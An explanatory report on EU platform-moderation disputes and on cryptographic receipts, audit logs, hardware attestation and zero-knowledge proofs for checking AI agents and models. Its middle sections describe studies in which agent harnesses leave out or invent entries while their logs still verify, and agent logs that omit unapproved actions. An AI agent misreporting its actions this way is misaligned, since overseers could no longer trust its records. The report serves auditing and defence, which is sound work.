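Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, of which about 12,400 were eligible, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It had made nearly 10,300 decisions by the end of March, taking 65 days on average. In 72 percent of them, the platform had not supplied the content, so the center made a "default decision" in the user's favor without judging the case. When it could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59 percent of the time.

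| Type of dispute | Eligible disputes | Decisions after reviewing the content | Platform overruled after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform suspended an account | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Platform removed content | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Platform left reported content up | Nearly 5,000 | More than 2,100 | 63% |

If content is still online, the center can often review it through a link from the user. For a suspended account, it asks the platform for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. In some cases platforms said they couldn't find the content, and in others they sent only the text of the user's profile.

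The percentages in the last column cover only disputes that users chose to bring and for which the center had the evidence. The true rates would be higher if platforms tend to withhold content when their case is weak, but the rates may be about right if platforms can't find the content.

A proper review of a dispute can lead to removed content being restored. A Czech photographer complained in December 2025 that Facebook had removed a nude photo with blurred nipples. The center decided that the photo complied with Meta's rules if only adults could see it, and Meta restored it in March 2026.

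Many users never take a dispute to the center. Pinterest submitted about 169 million statements of reasons in the second half of 2025, but the center received only eight eligible disputes about Pinterest between September 2025 and March 2026. The center suggests that Pinterest could tell its users more clearly about dispute bodies. Pinterest users may also care less about losing a saved image than users of other platforms do about losing an account.

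### Whether platforms comply

The center doesn't get consistent information on whether platforms carry out its decisions. It sent them more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from three civil society groups, mostly about hate speech, and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out.

User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, has better figures. In its 2025 cases, TikTok handled the content as the body recommended almost 90 percent of the time, compared with about 13 percent for Meta's platforms. Users got what they wanted in 69 percent of cases against TikTok, 53 percent against LinkedIn and less than 7 percent against Meta. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their co-authors work for a company that sells moderation software, so all have an interest in the system's growth, but that doesn't easily explain such a large gap between platforms.

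User Rights also had trouble getting evidence. Of the cases where it expected the platform to supply the restricted content, it decided 66 percent on the basis of missing information, nearly always in the user's favor. Platforms can ignore these decisions, so refusing to cooperate costs them little more than the fee.

### Researchers' access to platform data

Article 40 could give outside reviewers the evidence missing from the database. It covers platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. Researchers can ask them for data that are already public, and since October 2025 researchers approved by a national regulator can also request internal data to study risks to society. In principle, a team could obtain 1,000 photos that a platform had removed for nudity and count how many the platform's rules allowed.

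In practice, the team might receive only totals. The DSA doesn't define "data", and Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that platforms interpret the word narrowly to mean aggregated and anonymized datasets. A table showing how many photos a platform removed each month would not show whether any of the removals were mistakes.

The Commission's enforcement has concentrated on public data. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to request such data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access. In July 2026 it approved X's plan for complying with the rules, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). X's owner, Elon Musk, is trying to overturn the fine, and the United States has announced it will join the case, as Law360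 reported in *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

By December 2026, fines under the DSA came to €870 million, 86 percent of it from the shopping platforms AliExpress and Temu, according to *EU's Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise* (Scott, 2026). X's fine accounts for the rest, so the Commission had not yet fined Meta or TikTok. It opened a six-week public consultation on the DSA on 4 December. In August it had added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). That designation extends Article 40 to an AI system that people use directly.

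### Whether reviewers or users gain more

Reviewers can use the database to find late filings, implausible entries and missing decisions, which no single user could notice. They learn much less from it about the quality of moderation. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.58 billion statements from the eight months around the European elections of June 2024. It found no meaningful change in how platforms reported moderating content, but couldn't establish whether the platforms had changed nothing or had made changes that didn't show up in the database.

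The form has no field for the result of an appeal, so a reviewer can't pick out the decisions that platforms later reversed and use them to look for rules that platforms often misapply. The Commission could add this field without publishing anyone's post.

The standard format suits reviewers because they can count coded entries across millions of cases, while users depend more on the free text about their own post. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) analyzes 353 million statements from the first 100 days. It uses a smaller version of the files that leaves out the longest text fields, which the researchers had checked in a sample and found uninformative for their questions.

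Better statements of reasons would help users prepare a complaint, but many already win without them because they know what they posted and someone at the platform has to review the decision again. For people with suspended accounts, the larger obstacle is that dispute bodies rarely see the evidence. The EU could require platforms to restore an account whenever they fail to supply the post that led to the suspension. This would give platforms a strong reason to cooperate, but it would also restore some accounts that deserved suspension, since Appeals Centre Europe agreed with the platform in about two-thirds of the suspensions it could review.

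## Receipts and audit trails for what AI agents do

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that uses other software to carry out tasks such as sending an email, issuing a refund or submitting a loan application. The company that runs the agent usually keeps the only log of what it did, so a customer whose agent gave a lender the wrong income has to ask that company what happened. The EU's moderation database has a similar weakness, since each platform writes its own entries.

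Cryptography can make it hard to change a log of an AI agent's actions unnoticed, and it can give people outside the company something to check the log against. It helps much less with actions that nobody recorded.

### Hashes, signatures and chains

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single digit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. Someone who noted the hash of a lender's record in March can recompute it in June to check whether the record has changed.

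A digital signature shows who issued a record, which a hash alone doesn't. The lender keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Software uses the private key and the record to produce a signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the record. A lender that has signed a record showing one missed payment can't later plausibly deny issuing it.

Signatures on separate records don't stop a company from deleting one of them. A hash chain helps by making each entry's hash depend on the one before:

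hash of entry 6 = H(hash of entry 5, content of entry 6)

H stands for the hash function. If someone edits entry 5, its hash changes and no longer matches the value in entry 6. In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) tested a small program that keeps such a chain. In 2,000 trials, it detected every edited, reordered, deleted or inserted entry, as the design guarantees. Checking a chain of 100,000 entries took 1.2 seconds.

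However, a company that controls the storage can edit entry 5 and recompute every later hash, and the new chain will pass the same check. It can also delete the newest entries, and the shorter chain will still be valid. To expose either change, someone outside the company has to keep a copy of the latest hash.

### Finding one record in a Merkle tree

With a chain, an applicant who wants to confirm that her record is in the log may have to work through many other entries. A Merkle tree reduces this to a few hashes. Suppose a lender makes four decisions in a day, A, B, C and D, and hers is C. The lender hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs until a single value, the root, remains:

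- a = H(A), b = H(B), c = H(C), d = H(D)
- ab = H(a, b), cd = H(c, d)
- root = H(ab, cd)

The lender publishes the root and sends her two hashes, d and ab. She calculates c from her copy of the record, combines it with d to get cd, and combines ab with cd to calculate a root. If her result matches the published root, her exact record was in the tree when the lender published the root. If the lender's tree contained a version of C with a different number of missed payments, her result would not match.

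Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof. The proof needs three hashes for eight records and 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, for 1,048,576 records.

The check is reliable only if everyone sees the same root. A dishonest lender could show one root to the applicant and another to an auditor. In public logs, independent witnesses can guard against this by signing each root.

### A receipt for the refused loan

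The applicant needs a copy of her record before she can check it. A lender could give her one as a receipt when it refuses the loan.

| Field | Entry | Use in a later dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt number and time | No. 4518, 3 March, 10:02 | Exposes a gap if the lender's log has no such entry |
| Scoring formula | Version 7, with the hash of its file | Exposes a later switch to another formula |
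| Inputs | Income 40, debt ratio 30, missed payments 1 | Shows her the false entry |
| Source of the payment data | Name of the credit agency | Tells her where to ask for a correction |
| Result | 330 points, refused by software alone | Makes it hard to claim later that an employee decided |
| Signature | The lender's | Shows that the lender issued the receipt |

A receipt would also have helped CK, the Austrian phone customer. Her credit agency gave her a favorable score, which did not fit the phone company's refusal. If the agency had signed a record of the score it sent to the company, she could have compared that score with the one she was given. A receipt can't show that the lender ran version 7 of its formula. Hardware attestation and zero-knowledge proofs address that problem.

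The lender has to protect the other applicants when it lets her check her record. In the four-record example, it sends her d, the hash of somebody else's record. Nobody can calculate a record from its hash, but she could guess it. If incomes run from 0 to 200 thousand euros, debt ratios from 0 to 100 percent and missed payments from 0 to 20, there are only 426,321 combinations. If she could also guess the remaining fields, an ordinary computer could hash every combination within seconds and find the one that gives d. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) also warns that hashing does not keep easily guessed data confidential.

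The usual solution is to add a long random value to each record before hashing it and to give that value only to the person concerned. The hash then acts as a commitment, which fixes the record's contents without revealing them. Even the size of a stored record can reveal something about its contents, since a long medical entry may contain a scan or detailed notes. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) therefore proposes evidence records that are all the same length.

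### Logs that leave things out

All these methods protect a record after somebody has written it. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent's harness, the software that runs the agent, writes a false record. They made one harness leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The harness's hash chain passed the check in all 28 runs.

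Omissions also happen without intent to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, failed to record some of the model's tool calls (its requests to use other software) in 19 of 28 unmodified runs with one model. For example, when the model sent several calls at once, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection, so the record looked complete.

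Careful readers often miss alterations to a record. The researchers made one hard-to-spot change in each of 115 records. One AI model flagged 49 percent of the altered records and 5 percent of the originals, while panels of three people flagged 37 percent and 10 percent. In a later set of runs, the researchers compared the records with a second log, which their test environment kept outside the harness. They found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

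It matters who keeps the second log, because a company that runs both the agent and the test environment controls both logs. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

### Receipts signed by the receiver

In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's request sign the receipt. The agent's operator can omit or rewrite entries in its own log, but the receiving service saw the request and has its own signing key. Figuera compares the service to a notary and calls the protocol Sello.

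Suppose a woman asks an AI agent to apply for a loan on her behalf. The protocol would work like this:

1. The agent carries a signed access token that contains the woman's public encryption key. If the agent replaced the key with another one, the token's signature would no longer fit.
2. The agent sends the application and the token to the lender, which checks the token and accepts or rejects the request.
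3. The lender writes a receipt with the type of action, the time, the outcome, and hashes of the application and the reply. It encrypts the receipt so that only the woman can read it, then signs it.
4. The lender sends the receipt to a public log, which is a Merkle tree with independent witnesses. The log returns a proof that it has added the receipt.
5. The woman searches the log for the hash of her token. She checks the proof and the lender's signature, and decrypts the receipt with her private key.

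A receipt that passes these checks shows that someone with the lender's key vouched for the request. Neither the agent nor its operator can forge one. But the receipt contains only a hash of the application, so the woman also needs a copy of what the agent sent. If the agent gives her a copy that doesn't match the hash, she knows the copy is wrong but not what the lender received. The format has optional fields in which a lender could include the full text or its reasons.

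The protocol assumes that the lender and the woman keep their private keys secret, and that she has a trustworthy list of which public key belongs to which service. A thief with the lender's key could sign false receipts and backdate them. Sello therefore uses the time the log added a receipt, and rejects the receipt if the lender had canceled the key before then. Figuera also assumes that at least one of the services an agent uses is honest, because a service that colludes with the operator can sign a receipt for something that never happened.

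Computing time and storage are not much of an obstacle to using receipts. On a laptop, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28, excluding the time to send it to a public log. A receipt is 467 bytes long.

The harder problem is persuading services to take part, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. A lender has little reason to sign evidence that a customer might use against it. Figuera suggests that regulators could require receipts, that payment systems could pay only services that issue them, or that customers might pay more for such services.

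Sello also serves the agent's owner, who may not be the person affected. If a lender uses its own agent to refuse applicants, the lender can read the receipt but the refused applicant can't. Figuera sketches an extension that would also encrypt each receipt for a regulator. The same technique could in principle give the applicant a copy, which would be more useful to her than a public log of receipts she can't read.

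### Proving that nothing is missing

A receiver's signature makes it harder to hide an action, but only if the agent used a service that issues receipts. Figuera concedes that an agent which avoids such services leaves an empty log, just like an agent that did nothing. The log's operator could also return ten receipts when there are twenty, and all ten would pass every check. To guard against this, the owner could download and search the whole log, or services could send each receipt to several logs. The operator could also sign a statement that the answer is complete, so that finding an omitted receipt later would prove the statement false.

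Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, explains why omissions are much harder to rule out than edits. In an invented case, a firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends to outsiders. The firm's policy requires an approval that names the recipient and the attachment and is recorded by a separate server. The agent's log for March has valid signatures and a valid hash chain, but it contains three emails with attachments, while the mail gateway, which a different team runs, recorded four.

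The auditor now knows that the agent's log may be incomplete, but can't tell who sent the fourth email, because people also use the agent's account. The agent's chat window recorded that a user clicked to confirm another email, but the server's complete log contains no approval for it, so that email alone disproves the firm's claim.

Confirming the claim would take much more. Zhao's proof compares two possible histories of the month. In one, a person approved every email. The other includes an extra, unapproved email that the agent left out of its log. The log is identical in both cases, so an auditor who sees only the log can't confirm the claim, however they analyze it. The auditor needs an independent record in which the extra email would have appeared.

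Receipts could provide part of such a record for decisions about people. If a lender gave one to every applicant, an auditor could collect a sample and look each one up in the lender's log. Any receipt without a matching entry would prove an omission. The auditor would need another way to find applicants who never received a receipt, such as checking the lender's incoming mail.

### When a record counts as saved

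Figuera suggests that a service can answer the agent at once and send the receipt to the log in the background. This avoids a delay, but if the service crashes before the log receives the receipt, the action has happened and its receipt may be lost.

Beshane examines when a system can truthfully report that it has saved a record. A computer normally holds new data in memory before writing them to disk, and a crash can erase anything still there. A system that replies before the disk has confirmed the write therefore can't guarantee that the record will survive. Beshane built a prototype that signs a receipt for each decision to allow or block a request to an AI system. Each receipt records whether the disk had confirmed the write.

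| What the prototype does before it replies | Median delay | Decisions per second |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the decision and records nothing | 0.001 ms | 1.7 million |
| Signs a record without waiting for the disk | 0.14 ms | 27,193 |
| Signs a record and waits for the disk | 16 ms | About 242 |

These figures come from one Apple computer running four tasks at once. For the last option, running eight tasks doubled the delay to 32 milliseconds and hardly changed the number of decisions per second, because the prototype saves records one at a time to keep them in order. Beshane tested only a simple rule on a single machine, so results elsewhere could be quite different.

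*No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) tests a system that must save each decision to a log before it answers an agent. Shaw caused crashes, network failures and full disks. In 70 runs with about 156,000 requests, every decision that reached the agent was in the log. Shaw then changed a database setting so that the system no longer waited for the disk before answering. Over five crashes, it lost seven decisions it had already sent, at least one each time. The log's hash chain was still valid after every crash because the missing entries were the newest.

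The safer design produces a different kind of misleading entry. In 287 cases the system saved a decision but the agent never received it. An auditor who finds "refund approved" in the log would therefore have to check the payment records to find out whether anyone paid the refund.

Shaw's system handled a median of 58.5 decisions per second for one customer before delays became too long. That would be about five million a day, more than enough for most lenders, and a loan applicant wouldn't notice a delay of a few hundredths of a second. The limit would matter more to a company whose agents take thousands of small actions per second.

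A company also has to decide what its agents should do when the log is unavailable. Shaw's system can either block the action or allow it and leave a note that it went unchecked. Blocking seems right for a refund, which can wait. For an agent that pays welfare benefits, a long delay might do more harm than a missing log entry.

### Draft standards and the AI Act

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has no finished standard for agent records. In May, *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* (Kuehlewind, 2026) proposed a working group called AUDIT. As of November, according to Shaw, the effort had led to an exploratory session but not yet a working group. A September draft, *Agent Auditing Architecture* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026), expires in March 2027 unless its authors update it.

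Several people have submitted their own drafts, which differ on what should happen when logging fails. According to Shaw, one requires a record before any high-risk action, while another recommends that tools that only observe an agent should generally let it continue. A third acknowledges that "no check of records can answer" whether every relevant action left a record.

Two IETF groups are working on related standards. One is drafting rules for the identity and permissions of AI agents, and its draft requires audit records that reveal tampering. Zhao points out that the draft's minimum fields include the requested action but not details such as the recipient, so a log could show that an agent sent an email but not to whom. The other group, SCITT, is standardizing signed receipts from public logs for supply chains. Figuera reports that SCITT had no draft of its own for the actions of AI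 agents as of May 2026, and used SCITT's signature format so that Sello could fit in later.

The EU's AI Act contains logging duties, although the 2026 amendments postponed them to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Under Article 12, high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require developers and deployers to keep the logs for at least six months. These duties apply to an agent only if its use makes it high-risk.

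Zhao objects that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. A lender could apparently comply with a log that it alone writes and stores. Two logging standards, one international and one European, were close to completion in September 2026 and may add detail.

Six months is also short for someone who doesn't yet know anything is wrong. The loan applicant who spends a year getting a raise might discover the false missed payment only after the lender has deleted the log. Colorado's three years would be long enough for her, but a signed receipt would be better because she could keep it as long as she liked.

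### False entries and aging signatures

A log can be complete and unaltered and still describe a bad decision. A correctly signed log would contain the false record of the loan applicant's missed payment, along with a penalty that might be unreasonable.

Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, proposes checking some facts before an agent acts. For example, an agent could prescribe a controlled drug only after separate services had signed statements about the patient's record, possible drug interactions and the prescriber's license. A lender's agent might similarly need a signed payment history from a credit agency. But Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that a valid signature shows only that the source made the statement. The agency could sign a history that includes the false missed payment, although the applicant would then know whose mistake it was.

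Signatures also have to remain secure for as long as people may rely on them. Beshane's prototype and Sello both use Ed25519, a common signature scheme that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break. Someone who broke it could forge a receipt with an old date. Published Merkle roots would limit the damage, because a forger couldn't add a new receipt to a tree whose root other people had already saved, as long as the hash function was still secure.

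Broken encryption would be harder to repair. Sello puts encrypted receipts in a public log designed to keep everything permanently, so anyone could copy them now and read them if the encryption failed later. The receipts contain hashes of what the agent sent, and the protocol adds no random value before hashing. An attacker who got past the encryption could therefore guess short or predictable messages, just as the loan applicant could guess her neighbor's record.

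On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. The companies did not name any algorithm or mention signatures, so their statement doesn't establish whether any of these receipts are at risk. Both plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027.

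Newer schemes can have weaknesses too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, though the attack affected no systems in use. A log's operator can prepare for such discoveries by re-signing its old roots with a new scheme while people still have reason to trust the old one. An applicant who has only a signed file on her phone would need the lender, or someone else she trusts, to do the same for her receipt.

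## Proving which software or model was run

A lender could give a refused applicant a receipt that lists version 7 of its formula when it actually ran version 8. A trusted chip can help by signing a statement about the software on a server. Apple uses such chips in Private Cloud Compute (PCC), the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. A company can instead give a mathematical proof that a particular model produced a particular result, without relying on a chip.

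### How an iPhone checks a server

Apple promises that a PCC server uses a request only to answer it, deletes it afterwards and keeps it from everyone else, including Apple's staff. Users of most cloud services have to take such promises on trust. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company's 2024 description of the design, explains what a phone checks before it sends anything:

1. Apple calculates hashes of all the code in a software release and adds them to a public log. Nobody can remove an entry without leaving evidence.
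2. When a server starts, its chip loads only code that Apple has signed. A separate security processor, the Secure Enclave, holds a private key that nobody can copy out.
3. The server sends the phone an attestation, a signed statement containing the hashes of the software it is running, along with the public key that matches its private key.
4. The phone checks the server's certificate and looks for the hashes in the log. If it finds them, it encrypts the request for that server.

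The phone needs the log because Apple's signature isn't enough. Apple could sign a version of the software that copied people's requests, and a server would run it. But phones wouldn't send that server anything unless Apple added that version's hashes to the log, where they would remain as evidence.

This gives the log more force than New York's published audits. A PCC server running unlisted software gets no requests, while an employer that never posts an audit can keep using its hiring tool, and candidates may not notice.

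Apple publishes the software itself within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if a relevant update comes out. Phones may therefore trust a release for up to 90 days before outsiders can examine it.

### What outsiders can inspect

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let anyone with a suitable Mac download each release, check that the log is consistent, and run the server software in a simulated environment with demonstration models. Apple has also published the source code of some components, including the program on the phone that checks attestations, and pays up to $1 million for reports of serious flaws.

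An outside researcher, Drinor, has already used the simulated environment to find a flaw in the program that sets up a server as it starts, according to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026). An attacker who controlled the server's configuration could have written files with full privileges and sent the server's operating data to another machine. Apple paid $150,000 for the report. The vulnerable program was part of Apple's official software, so a server running it would have matched the log. Attestation lets the phone check which software a server has, but somebody still has to find out whether that software is safe.

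*Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay from late 2025, points out that Apple's builds were not fully reproducible, meaning researchers could not compile the published source code and confirm that the result was identical to the software on the servers. They can study the compiled software directly, but a deliberate back door is much harder to spot there.

Users also depend on Apple's chips, whose security design is mostly not public, and on Cloudflare and Fastly, which relay the requests. The relays hide each user's internet address so that Apple can't steer one person's requests to a compromised server. This protection would fail if a relay company colluded with Apple. Apple also writes the phone software that carries out the check, so users have to trust that the check happens.

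An independent auditor examines how Apple sets up and protects the servers, and issues a report every quarter. Apple says the auditor gives no assurance about its AI services. The phone's check doesn't cover them either, so if the model summarized a letter wrongly, the phone would still accept the summary because the right software had produced it.

### Physical attacks on trusted chips

Many other companies protect data with trusted execution environments (TEEs), isolated areas of a processor that are meant to be safe even from whoever runs the computer. In October 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported TEE.fail, an attack on TEEs that came weeks after two others, Battering RAM and WireTap.

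*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a device placed between a server's processor and its memory to observe the data passing between them. The device used secondhand parts and cost less than $1,000, while earlier researchers had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The processor encrypts the data, but the same value at the same place in memory is always encrypted the same way, so the researchers could recognize repeated values and work out secret keys.

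One of these was an Intel attestation key from a fully updated machine. With it, they could sign a statement that a server was running protected software when it had no protection. They also passed off an attestation from an Nvidia AI chip in another computer as their own. According to Intel and AMD, these protections aren't designed to stop physical attacks. Intel told the researchers that it can't change the encryption on current processors with an update.

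The researchers did not attack Apple's chips, so their results don't directly apply to the original PCC servers. They also don't show that Apple's chips would withstand a similar attack. Apple designed PCC to limit the damage if a skilled attacker gets hold of a server. Each phone encrypts its request for only a small group of servers, and the attacker can't choose whose requests that server receives.

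The attack became more relevant to PCC in June 2026, when Apple extended the service to Google's data centers. The new servers use the Intel and Nvidia protections that Chuang and colleagues had defeated. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two extra safeguards. Apple keeps a tamper-evident list of every Google machine in the service, and for components that could leak users' data, it requires attestations based on hardware from at least two independent vendors. According to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), Google's contribution includes its own security chip, Titan, and open-source software for the host computers.

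An attacker who forged an Intel attestation on a computer at home would probably fail, because that computer isn't on the list and the attacker would need a second vendor's key. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only specific processors in secure locations. An insider who tampered with a listed server would be harder to stop. Apple said that the Google servers would reach the full set of protections gradually over the summer. iPhone users can refuse to send their data to Google Cloud, since their phones now ask permission before AI features do so, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple intros permission popup for AI features sending data to Google Cloud* (2026).

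### Similar services from Meta and Google

Meta's comparable service for WhatsApp can summarize messages that Meta is not supposed to be able to read. According to Meta (2025), the phone compares the server's attestation with a ledger kept by a third party. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), one of two outside assessments, names Cloudflare as that third party.

The other assessment found 28 problems before the launch, eight of them serious. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes one in which the server loaded some settings after the chip had measured the software. A malicious insider could have used those settings to load code that recorded every message, and the attestation would still have been valid. Attestations also contained neither a timestamp nor a random value from the phone, so an attacker who broke into one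 server could have reused its attestation indefinitely.

Meta fixed both of these problems. In all, it fully resolved 16 of the 28 problems, partly resolved four, and gave reasons for leaving eight minor ones unfixed. Trail of Bits blamed the way Meta had built the system and saw no fundamental flaw in TEEs, but it expected other companies to make the same mistakes.

Google released a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025, at first without source code and with only a summary of an outside audit. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* that Google has since published a tamper-proof record of its server software and the results of an independent audit. Devices will be able to check the software before they send personal data.

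All three services protect people who send their own data to a server. A loan applicant is in a weaker position because the lender already has her file, so she can't withhold it. The lender could run its formula in a TEE and attach the attestation to her receipt. But she would then be relying on the chip for protection against whoever physically controls the server, either the lender or a company it pays, and TEE.fail works with that kind of access.

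### One rule for everyone, fixed in advance

In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Kroll, Huey and colleagues proposed a way to check decisions that doesn't depend on a trusted chip. They argued that publishing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability, since a company can prove some facts about a program it keeps secret, and can publish one program but run another. Their basic requirement is "procedural regularity", meaning the decision-maker applies the same rule to everyone and doesn't design it to disadvantage a particular person.

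A lender could break this requirement by deducting 60 points for a missed payment from applicants it dislikes and 40 from everybody else. It could also refuse someone first and then adjust the formula to justify the refusal. The lender can't do either undetected if it publishes a commitment to its formula before anyone applies and then proves to each applicant that her score came from that formula. This works only if everyone sees the same commitment, as with the root of a Merkle tree.

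The proof should not reveal the formula. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data.

### Proving that the score is 330

The lender's formula contains four secret numbers: the starting value of 300 and the weights 4, −3 and −40. The lender can commit to each with a method that the cryptographer Torben Pedersen published in 1991. It uses two public numbers, g and h, chosen so that nobody knows how one relates to the other. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime number. To commit to a secret number w, the lender picks a random number r and publishes:

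C = gʷ × hʳ

The random number hides w. The lender can't find a different w and r that give the same C without solving a problem that mathematicians believe is infeasible for ordinary computers.

Multiplying powers adds their exponents, so the applicant can do the lender's calculation without seeing the weights. She takes the commitments to the starting value and the three weights, C₀ to C₃, and raises the last three to the powers 40, 30 and 1, which are the income, debt ratio and missed payments in her file. Then she multiplies everything together:

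C₀ × C₁⁴⁰ × C₂³⁰ × C₃¹ = g³³⁰ × hᴿ

The exponent 330 is 300 + 160 − 90 − 40. R combines the lender's random numbers in the same way, as r₀ + 40r₁ + 30r₂ + r₃.

The lender tells her the score and R, and she calculates both sides. If they match, the committed formula gives 330 for these data. To claim a score of 320, the lender would need another value of R that fits, and it can't find one. R reveals nothing about the weights that she couldn't already infer from her score. (In a full zero-knowledge proof, the lender would prove that it knows R without sending it.)

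This check could lead the applicant to the error in her file. If she enters her true figures, with no missed payments, the left side no longer matches a score of 330, so she knows the lender used different data or a different formula. If the lender has to state the data its proof refers to, she will see the false entry.

She can tell that the lender deducts the same amount from everyone, but she still can't judge whether 40 points is a reasonable penalty. The lender could prove more if a regulator demanded it, for example that the secret penalty is below some limit. The formula is so short, though, that a few applicants could still work out the weights by pooling their scores.

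Proofs like this could make audits more useful too. An auditor in New York tests a hiring tool, but a candidate can't tell whether the employer later used the version the auditor tested. If the auditor's report included a commitment to that version, the employer could prove that the same version had produced the candidate's score.

### What the proofs cost

The applicant's check takes a computer a fraction of a second because the formula only multiplies and adds. Most machine learning models also contain steps such as comparisons and exponentials. The company making the proof has to translate these into whole-number arithmetic and prove every step, which takes far more work than running the model.

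For small models, the time needed is manageable. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) used small neural networks of a kind that could score loans. Producing a proof that also covered an explanation of the decision took at most 1.5 minutes, and verifying it took 0.12 seconds.

Language models are much larger. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured 57.1 tokens (words or parts of words) per minute on an ordinary processor for a model with 270 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. At that speed, 500 tokens would take almost nine minutes.

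Specialized provers on graphics chips can handle larger models faster. The table shows results for models with seven billion parameters. The first two rows are for the proof system zkLLM. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes the protocol in the last row, which needs less computation.

| Method | Source of the figures | Proving time | Verifying time |
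|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* | 388.3 seconds | 2.36 seconds |
| zkLLM, 1,024 tokens | *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* | 33.6 seconds | 0.000018 seconds |
| Spot checks | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* | About 6 milliseconds | 12.44 milliseconds |

The two verifying times for zkLLM differ so much that the researchers probably timed different things. The difference in proving time may reflect the hardware and the settings. Even the faster proof took 341 times as long as running the model, which took about a tenth of a second. An employer that screened 1,000 résumés of this length would finish in less than two minutes without proofs and in more than nine hours with them. A candidate who waits weeks for an answer wouldn't notice the delay, but a company that runs a chatbot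 for millions of people could hardly afford the proofs.

Proofs for the largest models are becoming feasible. *Sable* (2026) reports a proof for a language model with 64 layers, or successive stages of calculation. The proof took about 92 seconds for roughly 4,000 tokens, after 24 minutes of one-time preparation on each machine, and a single processor core can verify it. Memory is another constraint, since most systems build one large proof for the entire model. *zkComposer* (2026) tries to reduce this problem by splitting up the work. *NanoZK* (2026) describes a method for proving each layer separately, so several processors can work on the proof at the same time.

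Spot checks take less computation because they test only part of the calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) tests a method in which the company first commits to the calculation and then proves a random selection of layers. The models tested ranged from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to one with 70 billion parameters. Suppose a company falsifies one layer out of 80 in every decision and has to prove eight. It has a 10 percent chance of getting caught on each decision, and about a 90 percent chance of getting caught at least once over 22 decisions. That might deter a lender from cheating routinely, but it gives a single applicant little assurance about her own refusal.

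The selection must also be unpredictable, because a company that could redraw it could keep doing so until it missed the false layer. Each proof in the lightweight protocol in the table also includes some of the model's weights, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to keep the model secret.

### Proving that an explanation is genuine

Yadav and colleagues designed ExpProof for cases where a bank would rather give a refused applicant an explanation she can't contest than reveal how its model works. If the model is secret, the bank can use one model to make decisions and another to explain them. It can also keep adjusting the explanation method until the explanations make discrimination look harmless.

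ExpProof uses LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's decisions about artificial applicants similar to the real one. The bank first publishes commitments to the model's weights and fixes LIME's settings, such as how many artificial applicants to create. With each decision, it sends the applicant an explanation and a proof that it calculated the explanation from the committed model with those settings.

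A bank could generate many sets of artificial applicants and keep the one that gave the most convenient explanation. To prevent this, ExpProof makes the bank commit to a random number in advance and lets the applicant send another. The sum determines which artificial applicants the program creates, so neither side can choose them.

Fitting LIME's formula inside a proof would be slow, so the bank fits it outside the proof. It then proves that no other formula would fit appreciably better, since checking a fit is easier than finding one.

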